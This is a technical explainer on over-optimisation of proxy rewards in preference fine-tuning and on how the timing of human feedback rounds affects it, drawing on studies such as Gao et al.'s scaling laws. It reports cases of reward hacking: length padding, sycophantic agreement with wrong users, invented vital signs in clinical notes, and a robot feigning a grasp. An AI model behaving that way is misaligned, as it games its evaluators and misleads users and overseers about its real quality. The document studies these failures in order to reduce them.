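# How the frequency of human feedback in preference fine-tuning affects over-optimisation of a proxy reward

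## What is over-optimisation of a proxy reward in preference fine-tuning?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of the model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people chose. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. They then train the language model using the reward model's scores, because people could not read and judge every answer that a training run produces.

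Over-optimisation happens when this training goes too far. The reward model's score is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Early in training, the score and the real quality of the answers rise together. Later, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economics adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on held-out ones. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from his course on RLHF, explains that an over-optimised model does improve on the proxy, even on held-out data, but those gains no longer bring it closer to the goal.

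### One round of training

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a compact account of the standard procedure. It starts from a language model that has already trained on examples of good answers. The field calls this model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. For a prompt $x$, the starting policy produces two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a person picks one. That choice is a label. (The unit can be larger: in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, labellers chose among four answers, which spread the cost of reading the prompt.)

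The next step turns labels into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, which depends on the prompt and the answer. Writing $r_1$ for the score $r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2$ for $r(x,y_2)$, the probability of a person choosing the first answer over the second is

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

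Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and three points about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the chances, and the zero point is arbitrary.

The reward model is typically a copy of the starting policy with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labels. Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a score difference into the probability above. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

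Finally, reinforcement learning changes the policy $\pi$ so that its answers score well, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over answers the new policy gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If each of the new policy's answers is about twenty times likelier than it was under the old policy, the divergence is about three nats. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

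This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", since the probabilities for each prompt still have to be rescaled to sum to one. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times as likely. The ratio is the same whether the extra point reflects a better answer or a mistake in the reward model, so a weak penalty amplifies the reward model's errors as much as real differences in quality.

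Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They also show that some penalty is necessary even with a perfect reward model, because without one the optimal policy loses its variety by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer.

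The other reason for the penalty is to keep the policy from producing answers too different from those the reward model was trained on, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI applied the penalty at every token when training InstructGPT "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model" (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the same objective for the same reason.

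### How a score comes apart from a preference

Answer length is the most familiar example. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested their reward model on pairs of summaries in which one was a labeller's improved edit of the other. The reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and separate human evaluators chose it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model was therefore biased towards longer summaries, which a check of its average accuracy would hardly have revealed.

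A reward model's bias towards longer answers does little harm when it scores ordinary summaries, but it becomes damaging when a policy is trained to maximise that score. Longer answers may well be better among those the reward model has seen, but the model extrapolates from them to lengths where extra words add nothing. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, trace errors of this kind to very limited feedback combined with a network that must score inputs it never saw in training. Training a policy to raise its score makes it more likely to produce those inputs.

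Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimisation with human judges. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies changed a little and others a lot, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with people's choices. This is the most direct evidence that over-optimisation occurs when humans judge the outputs, though it comes from one task and a handful of policies. Tracing the curve in detail would have required far more labels, which would probably have been too expensive.

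### The gold-reward simulation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label pairs of answers from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they held back 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies alone and scored the answers with both the proxy and gold models. Because the gold model costs almost nothing to run, they could measure the "true" quality at every point.

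They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling the policy itself never changes: it produces $n$ answers and the proxy picks the top scorer. In reinforcement learning the policy's weights change step by step, which is the case that matters most for training schedules. Both gave the same general shape, a gold reward that climbs, peaks and declines while the proxy reward goes on climbing. For a single reinforcement-learning run they fitted the gold reward as

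$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

with the starting policy's average reward at zero. (This $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the penalty weight $\beta$.) For best-of-$n$ the fit was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with constants of its own.

Differentiating the reinforcement-learning formula shows that the gold reward peaks at $d^* = \exp(\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1)$, with a height of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*$. It returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. Because $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a run that continues to about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak has lost all the gold reward it gained. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ and nearly the same $\alpha$. Because $d^*$ depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}}$, even a modest fall in $\beta_{\text{RL}}$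 moves the peak to a much larger distance.

The formula is only an empirical fit. Gao and colleagues chose it after trying several forms, and they note that it probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Stronger evidence supports their best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats) and which then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

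They also offered an interpretation of the two constants. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Such noise can account for a shallow slope, which they associate with $\alpha$, but not for a decline, which they expect comes mostly from answers unlike the reward model's training data, as in the length example. They did not test this interpretation separately.

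More labels helped, though less consistently than larger reward models did. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but the constants followed no clean law. In a small check, four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

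The most surprising result was that, at a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues compared it to early stopping and set it to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Stopping at the peak in gold reward is much easier in a simulation, where the gold reward can be measured directly. In real training, the proxy reward does not show when the peak has passed, so finding it takes new human judgements or some substitute for them.

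### What later work confirmed and revised

These experiments used GPT-3-era models, so their numbers are dated, but the shape of the curve still holds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in selection among finished answers, and in methods that train the policy on labels without a separate reward model. It also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy climbed to 72%.

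The missing law for the number of labels has a candidate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They propose that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Each term is a ceiling. A policy within $K$ nats of its start can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, where $\sigma$ is now the spread of gold rewards; this accounts for the initial rise with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ that Gao and colleagues had observed. And $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of $2M$ answers lies only about $\sqrt{2\log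 2M}$ spreads above the average.

A developer should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. A smaller divergence doesn't make full use of the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Returns diminish sharply, since by the formula alone, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%.

The fit is very good (an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels), although a plain logarithm did almost as well for that proxy, at 0.990. The theory bounds the gain but does not derive the decline past the peak. More importantly, Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers. They did not train a policy, and every comparison was between answers from one fixed starting policy. They leave human preferences and adaptive label collection to future work. The steep diminishing returns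 were therefore found for labels collected once, in advance, and may or may not hold for labels collected on the policy's answers as it changes.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee that a policy has avoided over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) contains a theoretical argument that the KL penalty can fail altogether when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers score far higher than they should. By giving such an answer very rarely, a policy can get a large average reward while staying close to the reference model in KL divergence, with no gain in real quality. This cannot happen if the reward function is bounded or light-tailed. Otherwise, whether training would find such a policy depends on the training dynamics.

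However, experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggest that the penalty can do more than stop a run early. Lowering its weight in stages worked notably better than keeping it fixed. Periodically resetting the reference policy, so that the penalty measures distance from a more recent policy, worked better still. The early-stopping result seems specific to fixed penalties in one setup, and the warning about hyperparameters that came with it was justified.

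### The prediction gap and the judgement gap

Everything so far concerns a reward model that mispredicts its judges. The judges can also be wrong. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model's score for an answer, let $r_{\text{label}}$ be the score that would perfectly predict the labels, and let $u$ be the score that reflects what people actually want. Then

$$\hat r - u = (\hat r - r_{\text{label}}) + (r_{\text{label}} - u)$$

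The first bracket is the prediction gap and the second is the judgement gap. Length can produce either. A prediction gap occurs when labellers prefer a concise answer but the reward model scores a long one higher, as sometimes happened in the summarisation experiments. A judgement gap occurs when labellers choose the long answer because it looks thorough, although it helps them no more than the short one. This gap remains even if the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

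Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction in their limitations section, where they separate the mismatch between reward model and labels from the mismatch between labels and human intent (one of their examples is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it). Their simulation measures only the first mismatch, because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth, which makes the second zero by construction.

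A riddle in their appendix shows both gaps. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples the proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. With a hundred samples it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. This is the prediction gap, which the experiment measures. With 30,000 samples the proxy picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Anyone who knows the riddle would say the gold model got this wrong, but in the simulation the higher score counts as an improvement. This is only one question, and scores on single questions are noisy. But more labels from the gold model on tornado-like answers could have taught the proxy to score them lower, while no number of its labels would have corrected the gold model's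 own mistake about the pothole.

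## What does the frequency of human feedback mean?

The starting policy seldom gives answers like the one about the tornado, but optimisation makes them common. A developer who wants people to judge such answers therefore usually has to collect labels after training has begun. This makes when to collect labels a separate decision from how many to buy. "More frequent feedback" can refer to either decision, or to several others.

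### What can vary

The total number of labels equals the number of rounds times the labels per round, so changing one of the three changes at least one other. Going from one round of 1,000 labels to four such rounds, for example, also quadruples the total. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds, each with labels on 1,000 prompts. When they pooled the data from all rounds so far, the last reward model trained on four times as much data as the first. Any improvement between rounds could then come from fresher answers or from more labels. They also tried drawing a constant-sized sample from all the rounds, which rules out the larger amount of training data as an explanation.

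Labels can also arrive unevenly over the course of training. In the online runs of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the number of labels due before the policy wrote its $n$th training answer was

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - (1 - n/E)^2\right)$$

where $N_0$ is an initial batch, $N$ is the total number of labels and $E$ is the total number of training answers. Halfway through a run, three quarters of the labels after the initial batch were already due. OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times at equal intervals in the label count, so about half of the retrainings fell in the first 30% of the run. An average rate would hide this.

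Human judgements also arrive some time after the model produces an answer, because people take time to label and OpenAI kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with its labellers. The newest labels therefore always concerned a slightly older policy. Shortening the delay leaves less time to check the labels, however. By the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, some of that worker's choices might already have gone into the reward model.

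Finally, people can judge a whole answer or only part of it, such as one step of a solution. A thousand labels on single steps are not interchangeable with a thousand labels on whole answers, even if people provide them at the same rate.

### Offline, periodic and online schedules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) defines three schedules and compares them using simulated labels. On an offline schedule, developers collect labels only on the starting policy's answers, train the reward model on them, and then train the policy without collecting more.

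On a periodic schedule, developers collect labels in rounds. The first round uses answers from the starting policy, and each later round uses answers from the policy trained after the previous round. After each round, the developers retrain the reward model, usually on all the labels so far, and train the policy against the new version. An offline schedule is a periodic schedule with one round.

An online schedule repeats a much smaller cycle throughout training. The current policy answers a small batch of prompts, people label the answers, and the developers slightly update the reward model and then the policy.

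In practice, an online schedule often differs from a periodic one in more than the length of its rounds. Asghari and colleagues restart both the reward model and the policy from their original weights in each periodic round, whereas their online version keeps updating the same two networks. Differences between their results could therefore come from the restarts as well as the timing of the labels.

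### One budget of 20,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 labels. She could collect them all at the start, in five rounds of 4,000, or in 313 batches of up to 64, the batch size that Asghari and colleagues used. In each case, suppose the policy trains for the same total number of steps, continues from where it was after each reward model update, and ends 25 nats from the starting policy.

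| | All at the start | Five rounds | 313 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the starting policy's answers | 20,000 | 4,000 | 64 |
| Labels on later policies' answers | 0 | 16,000 | 19,936 |
| Share of policy training on each version of the reward model | all of it | one fifth | about 0.3% |
| KL divergence between policies at successive corrections | 25 nats, with no correction | about 1 nat | about 0.0003 nats |

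The last row needs an idealisation. If rewards follow a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$, and the policy follows the exact solution given earlier for a fixed reward, then the KL divergence between the policies with penalty weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\beta_1} - \frac{1}{\beta_2}\right)^2$$

Divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so moving a fifth of the distance produces only a twenty-fifth of the divergence. Real runs don't follow this rule exactly, partly because the reward changes at every correction, so these figures give only a sense of scale. Even so, going from one round of feedback to five is enough to remove most of the divergence that builds up between corrections.

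The online schedule is weak at the start because its first reward model is trained on only 64 labels. Reward models in the gold-reward simulation needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than chance. If the same threshold applied here, the policy would train for about 31 batches, a tenth of the run, on nearly uninformative scores. An initial batch of labels, like OpenAI's $N_0$, is one way to avoid this. On the offline schedule, the reward model is trained on all 20,000 labels before the policy's first step.

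If the developer restarts the policy in every round, as Asghari and colleagues did, each of the five policies moves the full 25 nats from the starting policy. But by the fifth round, the reward model has trained on labels for answers from four earlier rounds, three of which used policies that had already moved about that far. The relevant distance is between the policy and the answers that people have labelled, which is the same as the distance from the starting policy only on the offline schedule.

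Restarting also takes compute. If the developer retrains the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far, with one pass over the data, five rounds require processing 60,000 training examples in total (4,000, then 8,000, and so on up to 20,000). Retraining after each of 313 batches would require processing about 3.1 million. Asghari and colleagues say they update their online models incrementally to avoid this extra compute.

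### Many scores for each label

Under all of these schedules, the policy can train without a new human label for each answer, because the reward model scores every answer. OpenAI's summarisation runs used 2 million scored answers and at most 60,000 human labels, or at least 33 scores per label. For the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 labels were enough, or 400 scores per label. The online schedule of Asghari and colleagues has a ratio similar to that of the summarisation runs, at 32 scores per label. For each batch of 64 labels, their policy writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, and the reward model scores them all.

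The policy gets frequent scores from the proxy reward even when human labels are sparse. In the sense that matters for over-optimisation, more frequent human feedback means more frequent corrections to the proxy, but not necessarily more scores for the policy.

"Sparse" has another meaning in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) calls learning from human preferences a sparse-reward problem because the reward arrives only after the policy has chosen every token in an answer. The reward would still be sparse in this sense if a person judged every answer.

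### Two meanings of "online"

A developer can collect labels once, train a reward model on them, and freeze it. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers and the frozen model scores them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) counts this as online learning because the policy trains on its own current answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) classes it as offline because the labels come from a fixed dataset, and reserves "online" for training that keeps collecting new preferences and updating the reward model.

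Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) write in an appendix to their survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, that the field has no unified definition of "online" and "offline". They call RLHF with a fixed reward model online because they treat the reward model as part of the environment in which the policy learns. Other researchers call the same procedure offline, objecting that a static reward model cannot consistently represent that environment.

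Papers still use "online" in different senses. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) uses it for preference updates on fresh data from the current policy. Chaudhari and colleagues had earlier used "Online-RLHF" for repeated rounds of human labelling and retraining, which is a periodic schedule in the terms above.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave online and offline algorithms the same fixed set of human labels. The offline algorithm trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The online algorithm trained a preference model on those pairs, then used it to rank new answers from the current policy. Neither algorithm received new human labels during training, so the comparison bears on the value of training a policy on its own answers, and only indirectly on the value of fresh labels.

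### Two meanings of "late"

How late in training a label comes is separate from how long after the answer it comes. Suppose an assistant recommends a laptop. A user who chooses between two recommendations as soon as she has read them gives immediate feedback, even in the final round of training. If she instead chooses after using the laptop for a month, she gives hindsight feedback, even if the starting policy wrote the recommendation and training has not yet begun.

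Labels collected late in training cover the newer policy's answers, so they can narrow the prediction gap. Hindsight gives judges more information, so it can narrow the judgement gap. Waiting for real outcomes makes it harder to do both, because a developer who waits a month for each judgement must either pause training or accept labels on answers the policy may no longer give. *RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by showing evaluators simulated outcomes, so hindsight feedback need not be infrequent.

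### The ideal comparison

To isolate the effect of frequency, an experiment would give every schedule the same number of labels, from the same judges and on the same prompts. It would also use the same compute and otherwise the same training recipe, and compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the same starting policy. The labelled answers have to differ, because the schedule determines which policy generates them.

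That last condition is hard to meet. Asghari and colleagues tuned each schedule separately. Their online version trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen answers, as well as on the labelled pair, and added a small constant to the training signal to stop performance from collapsing. Their offline version trained on random pairs, without the constant. They also plot performance against the number of labels rather than KL divergence. Their results are evidence about which complete recipe makes better use of labels, but not about how much of the difference is due to the schedule.

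Researchers may leave compute unequal between feedback schedules by choice, as well as because equalising it is difficult. Tang and colleagues chose not to equalise it and treated KL divergence as the budget instead. A developer with plenty of hardware and few labellers might agree with them, but an experiment on frequency should at least report how much extra training the more frequent schedule used.

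Keeping KL divergence equal across runs also takes some work, because using the same penalty weight does not guarantee it. OpenAI found that runs differing only in their random seed could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments it raised $\beta$ when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. On a periodic schedule, one also has to measure divergence from the original policy throughout. Some of Wolf and colleagues' variants start each round from a policy that has already moved and penalise only the movement since then, so the total divergence can grow well beyond what the penalty in any one round suggests.

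The experiment would also have to track gold reward as KL divergence increases, until well past the peak, over several random seeds. Over-optimisation is a decline in gold reward after a peak, so comparing runs at a single matched divergence would not be enough. More frequent labels would have reduced over-optimisation if gold reward peaked at a higher KL divergence or fell less steeply afterwards.

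As another worthwhile control, a developer could release the 20,000 labels in five rounds, retraining the reward model each time, but collect all of them on the starting policy's answers. Both this schedule and the ordinary five-round one would retrain the reward model equally often and on equally many labels, so if the ordinary one did better, the advantage would come from labelling the newer policy's answers.

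## Why should fresh labels reduce over-optimisation?

Training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, so labels on a newer policy's answers should reveal reward model mistakes that labels on the starting policy's answers would not.

### How training finds the mistakes

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a minimal example. The starting policy gives one of $K$ bad answers with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise gives a good answer. The true reward is 0 for the good answer and −1 for each bad one. The reward model also gives the good answer 0, but it gives every bad answer a positive score $\gamma$. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is $\epsilon(1+\gamma)^2$. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 1, that is only 0.04, so a test on typical answers would reveal little of this error.

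If training reaches the exact solution given earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of a bad answer rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the policy gives a bad answer 99.6% of the time. The reward model has not changed, but its mean squared error on the policy's answers is now about 4, a hundred times higher. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model's accuracy on the labelled answers guarantees little about its accuracy on the answers of a policy trained to maximise its predictions.

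About ten of every 1,000 answers from the starting policy would be bad, compared with 996 from the trained policy. If each label corrects only the answer it is given to, finding all the bad answers takes at least on the order of $K \log K$ labels on the trained policy's answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that labelling the starting policy's answers instead takes about $1/\epsilon$ times as many labels (here, a hundred times). A real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones, so it should need fewer labels in either case.

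These labels score single answers. Choices between two answers are less informative because they only compare those two answers. If both are bad, the choice doesn't show that a good answer would be better. In the example, about 2% of the starting policy's pairs contain one good and one bad answer, compared with under 1% of the fully trained policy's. The share peaks at 50% partway through training, when half of the policy's answers are bad. A developer who relies on pairwise choices should therefore collect some during training instead of waiting until the end.

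Dandapanthula and colleagues also ran an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at the start and 37.7% after optimisation against the judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting model's answers still left the error rate above 33%. With 256 labels on answers from a distribution in which half were wrong, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

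The researchers call this distribution the envelope. It is based on the policy that training against the uncorrected judge would produce, with extra weight on that policy's rarer answers. They also tested the envelope on clinical notes, with a judge that rewarded complete documentation and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. A language model rewrote the judge's criteria after seeing eight labelled notes. The labels came from another language model, which stood in for physicians. During training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the starting policy, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

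Both experiments test where to collect one batch of labels, so they don't show how often to collect them. But the extra weight on rarer answers suggests why one refresh may not be enough. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of bad answer by a point and another by half a point, and the two are otherwise equally good and equally likely. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained policy gives the first kind about 150 times as often. A round of labels on its answers would correct the larger error but barely change the smaller one, which further training would then exploit.

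Dandapanthula and colleagues also derive a general bound on the loss from training against an imperfect reward model. Let $J$ be the true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of labelled answers. Then

$$J(\pi_u) - J(\pi_{\hat r}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C_\rho \; \mathrm{Var}_\rho(u - \hat r)$$

where $\pi_u$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$ are the policies that result from training on the true reward and on the reward model. The variance is the reward model's error on the labelled answers, which labels can reduce. The coverage factor $C_\rho$ multiplies whatever error remains. It is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi_u$, $\pi_{\hat r}$ or any policy on the path between them, and its probability under $\rho$.

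In the minimal example, before any correction, the coverage factor is about 100 if all the labelled answers come from the starting policy. It is over 200 if they all come from the trained policy, because those answers include hardly any good ones. An even mixture reduces it to about 2, which is a strong argument for keeping old labels when new ones arrive.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already argued for feedback during training on similar grounds in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They said that people can close loopholes in the reward model as the policy finds them, which is impossible if the reward model is frozen. They also noted that feedback on the policy's own behaviour is only reactive, because the policy has to give a bad answer before anyone can label it.

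### Which mistakes fresh labels can remove

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways Goodhart's law can operate, following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. For example, a team that picks basketball players by height alone will pick some tall people who play badly. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation holds.

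Gao and colleagues give a formula for regressional Goodhart, using the noisy proxy described earlier. If the gold reward $X$ and the noise $Z$ both have a mean of zero, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

$$\hat x \; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected gold reward of 1. Cutting the noise variance to a quarter raises that to 1.6. If the noise comes from having too few labels, more labels will reduce it, whether they arrive before or during training.

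The timing of labels matters much more for extremal Goodhart. When the policy starts writing summaries far longer than any that people have labelled, labellers can reject them, and with these new labels the reward model no longer has to extrapolate to score such summaries.

In practice the two are harder to separate. Longer answers may tend to be better only because they contain more information. Gao and colleagues class this as causal Goodhart and expect it to behave like regressional Goodhart. But when a policy starts padding its answers, people label long answers that contain little extra information, so fresh labels could correct this mistake too.

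Noise can also do more damage than the formula allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Gold reward can therefore fall even when the policy stays within the reward model's training range. Fresh labels may miss errors like these, because a policy can raise its proxy reward with a hugely overrated answer that is too rare to appear in a small batch of labels.

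### The gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for a single run to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) in $k$ equal stretches, with fresh labels and a new reward model before each one. If the single-run formula applies to every stretch with the same constants, each stretch adds

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

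to the gold reward. Multiplying by $k$ and expanding the logarithm gives the total:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

Compared with a single round, $k$ rounds add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. The peak is where the derivative with respect to $d$ is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k - \beta_{\text{RL}} = 0$$

This gives a peak at $d^* = k \exp(\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1)$, where the gold reward is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*$. The distance to the peak and its height both grow in proportion to $k$, and the KL divergence at the peak grows with $k^2$.

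The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.15$, with natural logarithms.

| Rounds | Length of each stretch when $d = 20$ | Gold reward at $d = 20$ | Distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.01 | 10.3 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.09 | 20.6 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.17 | 41.2 | 6.19 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 7.25 | 82.5 | 12.4 |

With one round, the policy passes the peak about halfway to $d = 20$ and then loses a third of its gain. With four rounds, each reward model guides the policy for a distance of only 5, less than half the distance at which it would start to do harm. At $d = 20$, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 2.08, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

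The extra gain depends on $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ but not on $\alpha$, so refreshing helps most when the reward model extrapolates badly. Gao and colleagues infer that repeated rounds do not reduce regressional Goodhart, which they associate with $\alpha$, but this follows from their assumption that $\alpha$ stays constant. Labelling answers that scored highly by luck might well reduce this error too.

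### Where the formula fails

The constants would stay the same only if every new reward model were as reliable near the current policy as the first one was near the starting policy. The policy would also need as much room for improvement in the last round as in the first, which is unlikely. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. If it gained less because it started higher, later rounds should also add less than earlier ones.

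The distances covered in each stretch of training add up only if every stretch moves the policy in the same direction. The evidence for this assumption comes from single runs without a KL penalty, where KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But a reward model that corrects its predecessor should change the policy's direction. If KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, four stretches of length 5 at right angles to one another would leave the policy 10 from the start, rather than the 20 it would reach by moving in one direction. If later stretches reversed earlier ones, the policy would end up even closer to the start, and some of the training would have been wasted.

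The formula also grows without limit as $k$ increases, because the single-run formula has an infinite slope at the origin and so predicts a very large gain per unit of distance for very short stretches. Gao and colleagues warn that their result can hold only up to some maximum $k$, which they leave to further research. The ceiling on gold reward described earlier gives an upper bound on that maximum, though the real limit is surely far lower. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the ceiling is $\sqrt{2}\,d$, and at $d = 20$ the formula with the illustrative constants exceeds it after about 8,900 rounds.

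One of the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried for a single run, $d(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log(1+d))$, has a finite slope at the origin. Applying the same derivation to it gives

$$R = d\left(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log\left(1 + \frac{d}{k}\right)\right)$$

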